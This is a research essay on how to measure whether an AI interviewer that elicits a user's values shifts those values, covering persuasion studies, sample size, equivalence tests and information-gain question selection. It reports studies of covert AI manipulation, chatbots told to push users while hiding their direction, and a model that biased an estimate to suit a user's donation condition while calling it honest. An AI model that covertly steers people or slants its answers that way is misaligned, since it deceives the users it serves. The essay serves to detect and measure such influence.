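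The students also knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and Guven and colleagues point out that this may have changed how they behaved. An evaluation of Mara's assistant doesn't need to hide this, since Mara will always know she is talking to a machine. But to learn whether the questions themselves differ, the evaluator could show the human interviewers' questions under the assistant's name and tell participants afterwards.

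Random assignment is hard to maintain when one arm uses human interviewers. Deng and colleagues included 24 interviews by professional moderators, but they recruited those participants separately and required each to book and attend a live appointment. People who do that may well be more patient or more interested than people who start an interview on the spot. The three arms cost about the same, roughly $5,000 each, so comparing them is a fair way to decide which method to buy but a poor way to measure how the AI affected participants' answers.

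Matching human interviewers doesn't show that an assistant avoids leading people, because human interviewers ask leading questions too. If the budget covers only three groups, the human interviewers are the best group to omit. For Mara's assistant, the better three are the current assistant, the same assistant with its emphasis reversed, and a fixed neutral questionnaire that includes "why?" and has as many questions as the assistant usually asks. Comparing the two versions of the assistant measures how much its emphasis shifts people's answers, and the questionnaire gives an idea of what people conclude when they think the matter over without that influence.

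## Adapting persuasion tests to influence nobody intended

Persuasion researchers have the most practice at measuring how a conversation with a language model changes people. They begin by giving the model a position to argue for. Mara's assistant has no assigned position, only instructions to find out what she values. An evaluator can use most of the researchers' method, but has to make some decisions that an assigned position would have settled.

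### How a standard persuasion test works

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used the standard design. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy stances from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for where people started:

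$$E = \bar{y}_{\text{persuader}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}.$$

The AI systems moved people by about 13 to 14 points. Elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes, moved them by 8.3, and professional canvassers by 6.9. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation correlated closely with how persuasive it was. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over the debaters disappeared.

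Google DeepMind has adapted the design to test for manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The model had a covert goal in two conditions. In one, it was also instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, called "non-explicit steering", it had no instruction to manipulate and was told not to deceive. A control group read information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could commit to an action and back their choice with money.

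Even non-explicit steering gives the model a side to favour, so a test of unintended influence needs a further condition in which the model's only goal is to learn what the person thinks. It also needs different cards, because Akbulut and colleagues made theirs favour the same side as the model. Comparing the questioner with slanted cards would miss any lean they share.

### What is missing without a target

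In a persuasion test, everyone knows in advance which direction counts as success. If nobody gave Mara's assistant a side, an analyst can call it steering whether people move towards convenience or away from it. The researcher also doesn't know in advance what to measure. A persuader tries to change one opinion, so the researcher measures that opinion, but an interview about location sharing might change how Mara feels about health records, or how firmly she states any preference.

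The influence is also unintended. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately getting around someone's capacity to reason, so a questioner without a goal may not fit the definition however strongly it influences people. The evaluator therefore has to measure the questioner's effect instead of judging its motive. Counting suspicious techniques can't replace measuring the effect. In the Google studies, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, and a judge's count of leading questions could be just as poor a predictor.

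### Predicting the direction from the model's leanings

One way to choose a direction is to find out which side the model favours. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a model's values influence its answers against the user's wishes. It used two methods that an evaluator can copy.

One method compares a model's stated preferences with its choices. Researchers asked models to rate leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the models to pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models picked their higher-rated activity more often than chance would explain.

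The other method uses pairs of prompts that differ in one detail. The researchers asked for an estimate of the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold in one version, or below it in the other. This detail shouldn't affect the estimate, so any difference between the versions reveals a bias. In one run, the user would donate only if the estimate was below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while repeatedly calling it honest. Asking a questioner whether it is neutral is therefore a poor way to test its neutrality.

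For Mara's assistant, the evaluator could have the underlying model make fifty choices between privacy and convenience, with the options in both orders. The evaluator could then ask the model to estimate what percentage of people regret sharing their location, telling it in one version that Mara will turn sharing off if the figure is above 30%, and in the other that she will do so if it is below 30%. Higher estimates in the first version would suggest that the model favours turning sharing off. Both tests should include the assistant's usual instructions, since these may change which option the model favours.

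The evaluator can register this prediction before recruiting anyone. It is only a hypothesis, because Betley and colleagues tested models' answers, not their questions or their effects on people. The prediction is more informative if it covers several topics, as in this invented example.

| Trade-off | Side the model favours | Shift beyond a neutral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or convenience | Privacy | 0.6 towards privacy |
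| Family or career | Family | 0.3 towards family |
| Saving or spending | Saving | 0.1 towards spending |
| Tradition or novelty | Neither | 0.1 towards novelty |

Across the three topics with a prediction, the average shift in the predicted direction is (0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1)/3, or 0.27 points. A shift towards privacy alone might occur because talking about location data makes people more careful. That explanation is less plausible if people also move towards the model's side on unrelated topics. A second model with the opposite leanings would be an even better test, since it should move people the other way if the model's leanings are the cause.

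The prediction can be wrong, so the evaluator should test for movement in both directions. When Betley and colleagues asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the user was considering investing in Anthropic, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google. A questioner could likewise lean against the side its model favours. If the model shows no lean, it may have no preference on that topic, or its preference may not affect that task. Neither result rules out an effect on people.

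### Questioners told to push each way

The experiment on people needs the same pair of positive controls as the simulations, one pushing towards privacy and one towards convenience. They check that the test can detect steering and provide a scale for judging the size of the ordinary assistant's effect.

Teng and colleagues wrote a useful template for such a questioner. In its instructions, they described their chatbot as an ethics coach with a "neutral position", but told it to move people's moral judgements in a chosen direction. It had to raise considerations through questions and comparisons, end each turn with a key question, and never reveal which way it was pushing. A chatbot with these instructions resembles a leading interviewer much more closely than a debater does. The conversations lasted only five minutes, and participants spoke while the chatbot replied in text.

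Suppose the neutral questionnaire shifts people by 0.3 points and the assistant shifts them by 0.9, as in the earlier example, and the evaluator adds the two pushing versions.

| Questioner | Shift towards privacy | Beyond the neutral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Told to push towards privacy | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Ordinary assistant | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Neutral questionnaire | 0.3 | 0 |
| Told to push towards convenience | −0.5 | −0.8 |

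The ordinary assistant has half the effect of a questioner that is trying to move people towards privacy (0.6 points versus 1.2). This ratio is easier to interpret than 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. The comparison is fair only if the versions that try to persuade ask about as many questions as the assistant, at about the same length. The unrestricted AI persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments wrote 294 words per message, and almost any interviewer would look harmless compared with them.

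The defence-spending study by Wise and colleagues comes close to this design. They told one chatbot to persuade people to decrease the US military budget, another to persuade them to increase it, and a third to ask balanced questions and avoid persuading. Rahman and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a model told to stay neutral can still move preferences.

| Chatbot | People | Average change on the eight-point scale |
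|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 99 | −0.44 |
| Neutral | 123 | −0.25 |
| Increase | 116 | +0.18 |

The support for that claim is weak. The neutral group's fall was not significant after correction, and every group talked to a chatbot about defence, so the experiment can't separate the neutral chatbot's influence from the effects of thinking about the subject or answering twice. In the detailed results, the "increase" chatbot differed significantly from the neutral one but the "decrease" chatbot did not (p = 0.41), although the summary of findings reports that both did.

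The two persuaders still allow a rough check of whether the neutral chatbot leaned to one side. The midpoint between their effects is −0.13, and the neutral chatbot's effect was 0.12 points closer to "decrease" than that. Given the published spread of answers, the margin of error on this difference is about 0.25 points, so there is no good evidence of a lean. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the midpoint represents neutrality only if people are equally easy to move in both directions.

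A study also needs a neutral group to tell whether persuasion backfires. Wise and colleagues report that 12 of 35 conservatives wanted more defence spending after talking to the "decrease" chatbot, but so did 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one. They also classify about half the liberals who talked to the "increase" chatbot as backfiring, based largely on what those people wrote. Only 7 of the 62 lowered their rating, compared with 9 of 68 in the neutral group. Most of this apparent backfire would probably have occurred without any attempt to persuade.

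### Change on topics the dialogue never raised

The questions about Mara's photos and about price versus quality were included to detect tiredness, but they can also show how far influence spreads. The evaluator should decide beforehand which answers could plausibly change. Otherwise, the evaluator could interpret a shift in the photo answers as either spillover or noise, whichever was more convenient.

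The existing evidence suggests that a chatbot's influence on one opinion has limited effects on others. In the defence study, even national security spending, the closest of the other items, showed no significant difference between the chatbots. Teng and colleagues asked participants how immoral each act was and how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved, but instructed the chatbot to change only the judgement of immorality. Punishment ratings also moved in the chatbot's direction at first, but after two weeks they did not differ significantly overall from the control. Both studies could have missed small effects.

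People's own words can reveal influence that rating scales weren't designed to measure. Rahman and colleagues took the advice participants wrote after talking to a model and compared it with the model's messages to them and with the same model's messages to someone else about the same dilemma. The share of content words that matched was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the participant's own conversation. This method doesn't require researchers to guess the topic or direction of the influence.

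In interviews, a questioner often repeats what the person has just said, so some of the matching words may have come from the person. The measure is much more useful if the evaluator counts only words that the questioner introduced. Suppose Mara never mentioned "exploitation" until the assistant did, and a week later she uses the word to explain her settings to a friend. The assistant has then probably affected how she thinks about the choice, even if her rating is still 4.

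### Measuring again after the conversation fades

The effect of deliberate persuasion can shrink greatly over several months without disappearing. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants to rate the same policy stances again, five to ten months after the conversations. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

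If the effect of Mara's assistant faded at the same rate, a shift of 0.6 points would shrink to about 0.09. An evaluator who measured only after several months would probably find nothing, although the assistant might have spent those months acting on the shifted profile. A measurement after several months can therefore supplement the immediate and one-week measurements, but not replace them.

The moral-judgement study illustrates why the delayed measurement needs its own comparison. In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues compared the scenarios people discussed with ones they rated on the same side of the scale but never discussed. Ratings of the discussed scenarios changed more during the session, in both directions. This makes it harder to attribute the immediate effect to regression toward the mean, though the result for leniency only just reached significance (p = 0.045).

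Over the next two weeks, ratings of the undiscussed scenarios that started high also fell significantly, while ratings of the discussed ones held steady. The paper treats this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But if ratings of the undiscussed scenarios moved towards those of the discussed ones, some of the chatbot's apparent effect had disappeared. To show how much remained, an evaluator should report the gap between the two sets of ratings at the final measurement, as well as whether each set changed.

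### Whether people noticed

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. That is indirect evidence at best, since someone can notice that an interviewer favours one side and still like the interviewer. It is better to ask participants directly whether the interviewer seemed to favour one side, after measuring all their preferences so that the question can't affect the measurements.

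"Did the assistant favour privacy, convenience or neither?" is a simple version. Some people will say "privacy" whatever happened, because they expect a conversation about location data to lean that way. The evaluator can allow for this by comparing the two pushing questioners:

$$\text{noticing} = P(\text{says privacy} \mid \text{pushed to privacy}) - P(\text{says privacy} \mid \text{pushed to convenience}).$$

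If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second say "privacy", the real rate of noticing is closer to 10% than to 70%. Researchers should ask separately whether the conversation changed the person's own view, since people may notice a lean and believe that it didn't affect them.

Studies of writing assistants suggest that noticing a model's influence may not offer much protection against it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had people write about whether social media is good for society with a language model whose suggestions favoured one side. Afterwards, the writers' own attitudes leaned towards that side. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of this work, most participants were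 unaware of the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. The interactive assistant also shifted attitudes more than the same suggestions presented as static text.

These assistants suggest text for people to accept, while a questioner leaves people to write their own answers, so the influence could be weaker in an interview. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a notice saying "this assistant may be biased" would protect Mara. The developer could test the notice by showing it to a random half of participants and comparing how far each half's views shift.

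### A persuader's effect is not a ceiling

A questioner with no goal probably has less influence than the best deliberate persuader, at least over opinions on the persuader's chosen topic. The AI's advantage seems to come from facts, and an interviewer usually states few of them. There is also little sign that gentle questioning is more powerful. In 71% of the human-led conversations, Hackenburg's persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

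But persuasion tests leave out much of what can go wrong in value elicitation. They measure people's opinions only after the conversation, so they can miss answer distortion. They also tend to use policy questions on which many people already have opinions, rather than unsettled trade-offs, where views are probably easiest to shift. Most cover a single session, whereas Mara's assistant may interview her every month.

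A small average effect can matter when one questioner interviews a great many people. Suppose a survey uses K human interviewers, whose leans vary around zero with a standard deviation of σ. If each conducts the same number of interviews, the typical error in the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

With 400 interviewers and a σ of 0.5 points, the error is 0.025 points. A language model with a lean of 0.1 points would cause four times as much error, because it leans the same way in every interview. Real interviewers share some assumptions too, so their leans won't cancel out as fully as this calculation assumes. Dividing the interviews among several models might not help much, because in Rahman and colleagues' study, models from three companies shifted people's values in nearly the same direction.

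Small shifts can also change decisions. Anthropic's model interviewed 80,508 people. Suppose a model interviewed the same number about location sharing, and an app turned sharing off for anyone who scored above 4. If scores followed a bell curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, raising every score by 0.1 would change the setting for about 2.7% of people, or roughly 2,100. Hardly any of them could tell from their own interview that the model had caused the change.

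## Sample size and the meaning of a null result

A shift of a tenth of a point can matter when one model interviews tens of thousands of people, but a small study will usually miss it. Suppose an evaluator compares 25 people who talked to Mara's assistant with 25 who filled in the neutral questionnaire, and finds no statistically significant difference. The assistant may have had no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Before running the study, the evaluator can calculate how large a shift would have to be for the study to be likely to detect it.

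### How many people to recruit

The power of a test is its chance of finding a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none. For two groups of equal size, Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the number of people per group as

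$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation (SD) of people's scores. The two z values, from the bell curve, are 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for 80% power. If δ is measured in SDs, the formula reduces to about 15.7/δ². The table assumes that scores on Mara's seven-point scale have an SD of 1.5.

| Difference | On Mara's scale | People per group |
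|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 0.15 points | 1,570 |
| 0.2 SD | 0.3 points | 392 |
| 0.33 SD | 0.5 points | 141 |
| 0.4 SD | 0.6 points | 98 |
| 0.8 SD | 1.2 points | 25 |

Halving the difference a study needs to detect quadruples the number of people it requires. The advance statement for Mara's assistant set the threshold for steering at half a point, so the study needs about 141 people in each group. With 25 per group, it would detect a shift of that size only about one time in five.

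Small studies can also mislead when they find a significant effect. With 25 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, any significant estimate in the right direction will be nearly three times that size or larger.

### What the first measurement saves

The evaluator needs fewer people if they use each person's first score to predict the second, then compare how far the groups depart from the prediction. This method, called analysis of covariance, multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. A correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts 392 people per group to about 200. Subtracting the first score from the second is simpler, but multiplies the number by the larger factor 2 − 2ρ.

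| Correlation | Second score only | Subtracting the first score | Adjusting for the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 392 | 549 | 357 |
| 0.5 | 392 | 392 | 294 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 235 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 392 | 78 | 74 |

When the correlation is below 0.5, subtraction is worse than ignoring the first measurement, because it adds more noise than it removes.

A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations between patients' first and later reports of their health in 20 trials, and the average was 0.50. The reports were collected from one week to two years apart, and the correlation declined with time. Values may be more stable than reported health, but an evaluator who wants to detect a shift after a week should use a one-week correlation, which a small pilot study can estimate.

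*Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* cautions that the smaller sample size depends on strong assumptions. One is that scores are equally spread out before and after. A questioner that pushes people towards the extremes would violate this assumption.

The calculation also includes only people who finish. About a third of the people recruited for the defence-spending study were not included in the analysis. At that rate, a study would need to recruit about 306 people per group to end with 200.

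### Showing that a shift is too small to matter

A non-significant result doesn't show that there was no effect, though researchers often write as if it did. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this claim only on a non-significant result. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a study can rule out effects large enough to matter.

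This is called equivalence testing. The evaluator first sets the largest shift that would not matter in each direction, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a shift at or beyond the upper bound and one to rule out a shift at or beyond the lower bound. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the bounds. The invented results below use bounds of half a point either way and show the assistant's shift beyond that of the neutral questionnaire.

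| Shift | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | No detectable shift, and any shift is too small to matter |
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | A real shift, but too small to matter |
| 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | A real shift that may be large enough to matter |
| 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | Undetermined |

The first and last results are both non-significant, but only the first is good news for the developer. Equivalence tests need slightly more people than ordinary ones. According to Lakens, 80% power requires 429 people per group for bounds of 0.2 standard deviations and 108 for bounds of 0.4, if the true effect is zero.

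Choosing the bounds is harder than running the tests. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with lower back pain say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" after a change of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale. Nobody has a comparable figure for values. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* also had no precedent for its bounds, and used 0.1 standard deviations in its equivalence tests. A comparison of two groups would need 1,713 people per group for a bound that narrow.

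When there is no better basis for choosing the bound, Lakens suggests setting it at the smallest effect the study has enough power to detect. This bound reflects the study's limits, but it holds small studies to a lenient standard. With 25 people per group, it would be about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.2 points on Mara's scale, and few people would call a shift that large negligible.

The bound for Mara's assistant could come from the decisions the assistant makes. Suppose again that an app turns off location sharing for anyone who scores above 4, and that scores follow a bell curve centred on 4. A shift of half a point would change the setting for about 13% of people. If the developer would accept a change for at most 5%, the bound is only 0.19 points, and the test needs about 1,080 people per group, or 550 if the analysis adjusts for a first measurement that correlates at 0.7 with the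 outcome. That is a large study, but a popular assistant would interview far more people.

### When opposite shifts cancel

Even a very large study can pass an equivalence test while the assistant is changing everyone's scores. If the assistant raises half the participants' scores by 0.5 points and lowers the other half's by 0.5, the average shift is zero, and recruiting more people only makes the evaluator more confident of that.

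One check is to compare how widely individual changes vary in the assistant's group and the control group. In the earlier example, measurement error alone gave changes a standard deviation of 1.04. The opposite shifts would raise it to

$$\sqrt{1.04^2 + 0.5^2} = 1.15.$$

Detecting that increase in spread takes roughly 730 people per group, whereas about 70 would be enough if everyone had moved half a point in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues also warn that a study able to find a shift in the average can miss a change in spread, and they report the smallest detectable effect beside every null result. If a better instrument made scores as stable as the opinions in *The AI's Poker Face*, where the control group's correlation was 0.94, about 75 people per group could be enough to detect the wider spread.

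Analyzing change by starting position requires fewer people if the evaluator can predict which way each person will move. To detect a questioner that agrees with everyone, the evaluator can count every move away from 4 as positive, as in the exaggeration score for simulated users, and compare the average with the control group's. Shifts in opposite directions then no longer cancel out, so about 70 people per group are again enough.

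*DeliberationBench* (2026), which measures how conversations with language models affect people's views on policy, gives a simpler breakdown, with the shares of opponents, moderates and supporters of each proposal before and after the conversation. These shares would reveal a drift from the middle to both ends, but they would stay the same if ten supporters and ten opponents switched sides, so it is worth tabulating each person's position before the conversation against their position after it.

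Change may also depend on which topics the assistant raised. For example, questions about break-ins might move people towards privacy, and questions about bus times might move them towards convenience. Because people's own answers partly determine the topics, the evaluator should choose at random which topics the assistant emphasises with each person, then compare the groups. The evaluator should include all these checks in the advance statement, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing people will eventually find a pattern by chance.

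### GATE's finding of no shift

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), one of the first papers on elicitation by language models, included a check for influence. It introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a model questions someone and a model then uses the transcript to predict that person's decisions. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Only the bread questions come close to value elicitation. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked people to judge invented cases, answer yes-or-no questions or answer open-ended ones. Another group had up to five minutes to write a description of their preferences, which served as a prompt for the model.

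Everyone then gave yes-or-no answers to a fixed set of test questions. The peer-reviewed version, published under the same title (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), lists 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread and 54 email addresses. The main score was how well the model predicted these answers, but the answers would be a flawed standard if the model's own questions had changed them.

To look for such a change, Li and colleagues calculated the share of people who said yes to each test question among the prompt-writers and among those GPT-4 had questioned, then plotted one share against the other. If the questioning made no difference, the points should lie close to the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. Li and colleagues report that the points "generally hover around this curve", and write in the chart's caption that language model elicitation "does not shift human preferences".

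The study had 388 participants, with roughly 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method. Of these, 86 wrote prompts and 241 talked to GPT-4. The last two columns below are calculated from the group sizes. The margin of error is for a question that about half the people answer yes to. The detectable shift is the smallest shift in a person's overall share of yes answers that could be detected with 80% power.

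| Subject | Prompt-writers | Questioned by GPT-4 | 95% margin on one question | Detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 30 | 92 | ±21 points | 0.59 SD |
| Stealing bread | 30 | 91 | ±21 points | 0.59 SD |
| Email addresses | 26 | 58 | ±23 points | 0.66 SD |

If GPT-4's questions had raised the share of people who would excuse a particular theft from 50% to 65%, the study would have had about a 30% chance of detecting the change on that question. Some of the closeness to the diagonal is also weak evidence that the questioning had no effect. Nearly everyone gave the same answer on many test questions, and the points for those questions would lie near the line unless the questioning had a very large effect.

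Li and colleagues judged the pattern by eye and reported no test or interval for it. They could have used a permutation test, as they did for their main results. The test would shuffle the labels "prompt-writer" and "questioned by GPT-4" many times and count how often the points scatter as widely as in the real data. An equivalence test on the bread questions would have needed bounds of about 0.6 standard deviations to reach 80% power.

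The finding is reasonable evidence against a large shift in one direction, such as most people becoming far more tolerant of theft. The comparison group was also well chosen, because the prompt-writers had thought about the same subject for up to the same length of time. The check therefore tests what the model's questions added beyond reflection alone.

The null result can't support the caption's general claim. Li and colleagues took no measurement before the dialogue, so they couldn't see whether individuals changed. If GPT-4 had made ten people more tolerant of stealing bread and ten others less so, the yes rates would have stayed the same. Participants reported that the chatbot raised considerations they hadn't thought of, especially about bread and email addresses, and these could easily have shifted people's views in different directions. The caption also suggests that the chart pools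 all three kinds of questioning, in which case the effect of one kind could offset that of another. At least one printed question was loaded, since it asked how people view the role of societal systems in creating situations that compel someone to steal, which presupposes that those systems have such a role.

### Whether anyone has repeated the check

The 2025 version repeats the claim in the same words, still without a statistical test. It adds an experiment with Mixtral, an open model whose questions tended to stay on a single topic. One participant who liked post-apocalyptic fiction got repeated questions about it and finally asked to talk about running. Mixtral's next question was about articles on running in post-apocalyptic scenarios. Li and colleagues treat this as a quirk of the model, but such one-sided questioning could also shift someone's priorities.

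No later study appears to have repeated GATE's check with a model that only elicits preferences. *The AI's Poker Face* has the closest design, and it found a shift. It measured 616 people's opinions about feminism before and after they talked to a model or, in the control group, recorded their views without one. One group had a spoken conversation of up to 12 minutes with a model that had no assigned stance, and two groups talked to models that argued opposite positions. If the four groups were about equal, each had about 154 people. With opinions as stable as the control group's, a comparison of two such groups could detect a shift as small as about 0.11 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the smallest shift GATE could detect on the bread questions. But a model in conversation can volunteer opinions and arguments, so the result doesn't show what questions alone would do.

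Repeating the bread study properly would not be difficult. Each participant could judge 14 of the situations before the dialogue and the other 14 afterwards, with the two sets swapped for a random half of participants. If the two scores correlated at 0.7, ruling out an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 220 people per group, roughly seven times as many as wrote prompts on that subject in GATE. The first set of judgements would also let the researchers check whether people had shifted in opposite directions.

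## Scoring questions by information gained and preference change caused

To choose between two versions of Mara's assistant, an evaluator has to know how much each one learns and how much it changes people's preferences. Both matter because an assistant that asks nothing can't lead anyone, but it also learns nothing. The evaluator can measure preference change in points on the seven-point scale and information in bits, the usual unit.

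### Measuring an answer in bits

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If p is the probability that Mara puts privacy first, and 1 − p the probability that she puts convenience first, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 1 bit when p is 50%, which is as uncertain as anyone can be between two possibilities. It falls to 0.61 bits at 85%, and to zero when no doubt remains. Information gain is the entropy before an answer minus the entropy after it. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so methods for choosing questions use the expected information gain (EIG), which averages over the possible answers y. With θ for the preference in question,

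$$\text{EIG} = H(\theta) - \sum_y P(y)\,H(\theta \mid y).$$

Suppose half of all people put privacy first and the assistant knows nothing else about Mara, so it starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. It could ask neutrally whether she puts privacy first, and 85% of people on each side would answer truly. Or it could add that most people who think about it do. Then 95% of privacy-first people say yes, but so do 60% of the others. The probability that someone who says yes really puts privacy first is

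$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} = 0.61.$$

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 50% | 77.5% |
| Privacy-first, among those who say yes | 85% | 61% |
| Privacy-first, among those who say no | 15% | 11% |
| Information gained from a yes | 0.39 bits | 0.04 bits |
| Information gained from a no | 0.39 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.39 bits | 0.14 bits |

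Saying no to the leading question takes some conviction, so a no provides half a bit of information. But more than three-quarters of people say yes, and a yes provides almost none.

A questioner that treats the leading question as neutral will put the probability after a yes at 85% instead of 61%. To see what this mistake costs, the evaluator can compare the questioner's probabilities with the preference each person really has. If the questioner gave the true preference a probability of p before the dialogue and q after it, the realised information is

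$$I = \log_2 \frac{q}{p}.$$

When the questioner raises its probability for the person's true preference from 50% to 85%, it gains 0.77 bits, and when it lowers that probability from 50% to 15%, it loses 1.74 bits. Averaged over everyone who gets the leading question, the result is a loss of 0.05 bits. The questioner would have done slightly better by not asking, although it calculates a gain of 0.39 bits every time. An evaluator should therefore compute the realised information and ignore the questioner's estimate.

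### How BED-LLM picks its questions

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain (EIG) to decide what a language model asks next. At each turn, the model lists hypotheses about the user, and the program discards any that contradict earlier answers. The model then proposes several multiple-choice questions and predicts how a user who fitted each hypothesis would answer them. The program calculates each question's EIG, asks the one with the highest, and adds the reply to the history.

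The calculation relies on an equivalent formula, which takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts whatever uncertainty would remain if the questioner already knew θ:

$$\text{EIG} = H(y) - \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,H(y \mid \theta).$$

Their example is a game of 20 Questions in which the target is a famous man born in the twentieth century. Asking whether he is European gains 0.97 − 0.17, or 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as hard to predict, but it would still be hard to predict if the questioner knew who he was, so that question gains only 0.89 − 0.88, or 0.01 bits. Earlier methods often left out the subtraction. Without it, Choudhury and colleagues' method did no better at learning people's film tastes than a model simply told to ask informative questions.

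For the two privacy questions, the same formula gives 1.00 − 0.61 = 0.39 bits for the neutral wording and 0.77 − 0.63 = 0.14 bits for the leading one. A program that maximises EIG will therefore choose the neutral question without any rule against leading, as long as it correctly predicts that 60% of convenience-first people will agree with the leading one. In BED-LLM, that prediction comes from a language model. If the model predicts the same answers to both wordings, the questions get the same score and the program may ask either. This is a real risk because some language models, when standing in for people, react little to small changes in wording.

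*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains why a wrong prediction is so harmful. The EIG depends on the assumed answer model both for how likely each answer is and for what it means. The paper proposes choosing the question with the highest EIG under its least favourable answer model within set limits. Without these limits, the worst case is always that answers are unrelated to preferences, so no question would provide any information. If all the evaluator knows about the leading question is that 85 to 95% of privacy-first people and 15 to 60% of the others will say yes, the question's worst-case gain is 0.06 bits.

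In tests with simulated users, BED-LLM raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over plain prompting. It also recommended better films to 200 simulated users after five questions, though plain prompting came closer to matching it there. The advantage held when a different language model gave the answers, which is some evidence that the predictions needn't be exact. This is a mild test, though, because neither model is under social pressure to agree. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies what information different models prefer to pursue. Its simulation leaves out question wording and natural-language replies, so a study like this can reveal a one-sided choice of topics but not a leading question.

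### Converting people to make them predictable

So far θ has been fixed. Choudhury and colleagues assume that the questioner's current beliefs about θ don't depend on which question comes next, which they describe as a theoretical requirement of the approach. This assumption is reasonable for guessing a celebrity, since asking whether Elvis Presley was European doesn't change where he was born. But it may be false for Mara, because a question could change her values. Rahman and colleagues found that even chatbots they had instructed not to recommend anything temporarily shifted people's reported values.

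If a question persuades 40% of convenience-first people to put privacy first and leaves everyone else unchanged, the number of privacy-first people in every 100 rises from 50 to 50 + 0.40 × 50 = 70. The questioner can then guess "privacy" for everybody without reading any answers. That guess is right for 70% of the preferences people state after the dialogue, but for only 50% of those they held before it. Scored against the later answers, the question appears to have improved accuracy by 20 percentage points, even though the questioner has learned nothing about anyone. If the question persuaded 80% of convenience-first people, the same guess would be right for 90% of the later answers, compared with the 85% that the neutral question achieves by finding out what people think.

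Entropy has the same weakness. If a question converted everyone to the same preference, no uncertainty about their later preferences would remain, and subtracting the final entropy from the starting entropy would score the question at a full bit. But everyone would give the same answer, so the answers would carry no information about what each person preferred beforehand.

Many published evaluations use later answers as the standard, probably because it is natural to hold the interview first and the test afterwards.

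| Work | Standard for the predictions | Could steering raise the score? |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Yes-or-no answers after a five-minute dialogue | Yes |
| OPEN | 15 choices between news articles after a five-minute dialogue | Yes |
| Simulations of over 1,000 Americans | Surveys and experiments after a two-hour AI interview | Yes |
| *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* | Answers to 25 dilemmas after the interview | Yes |
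| *BED-LLM* | A simulated user's written profile | No, because the profile can't change |

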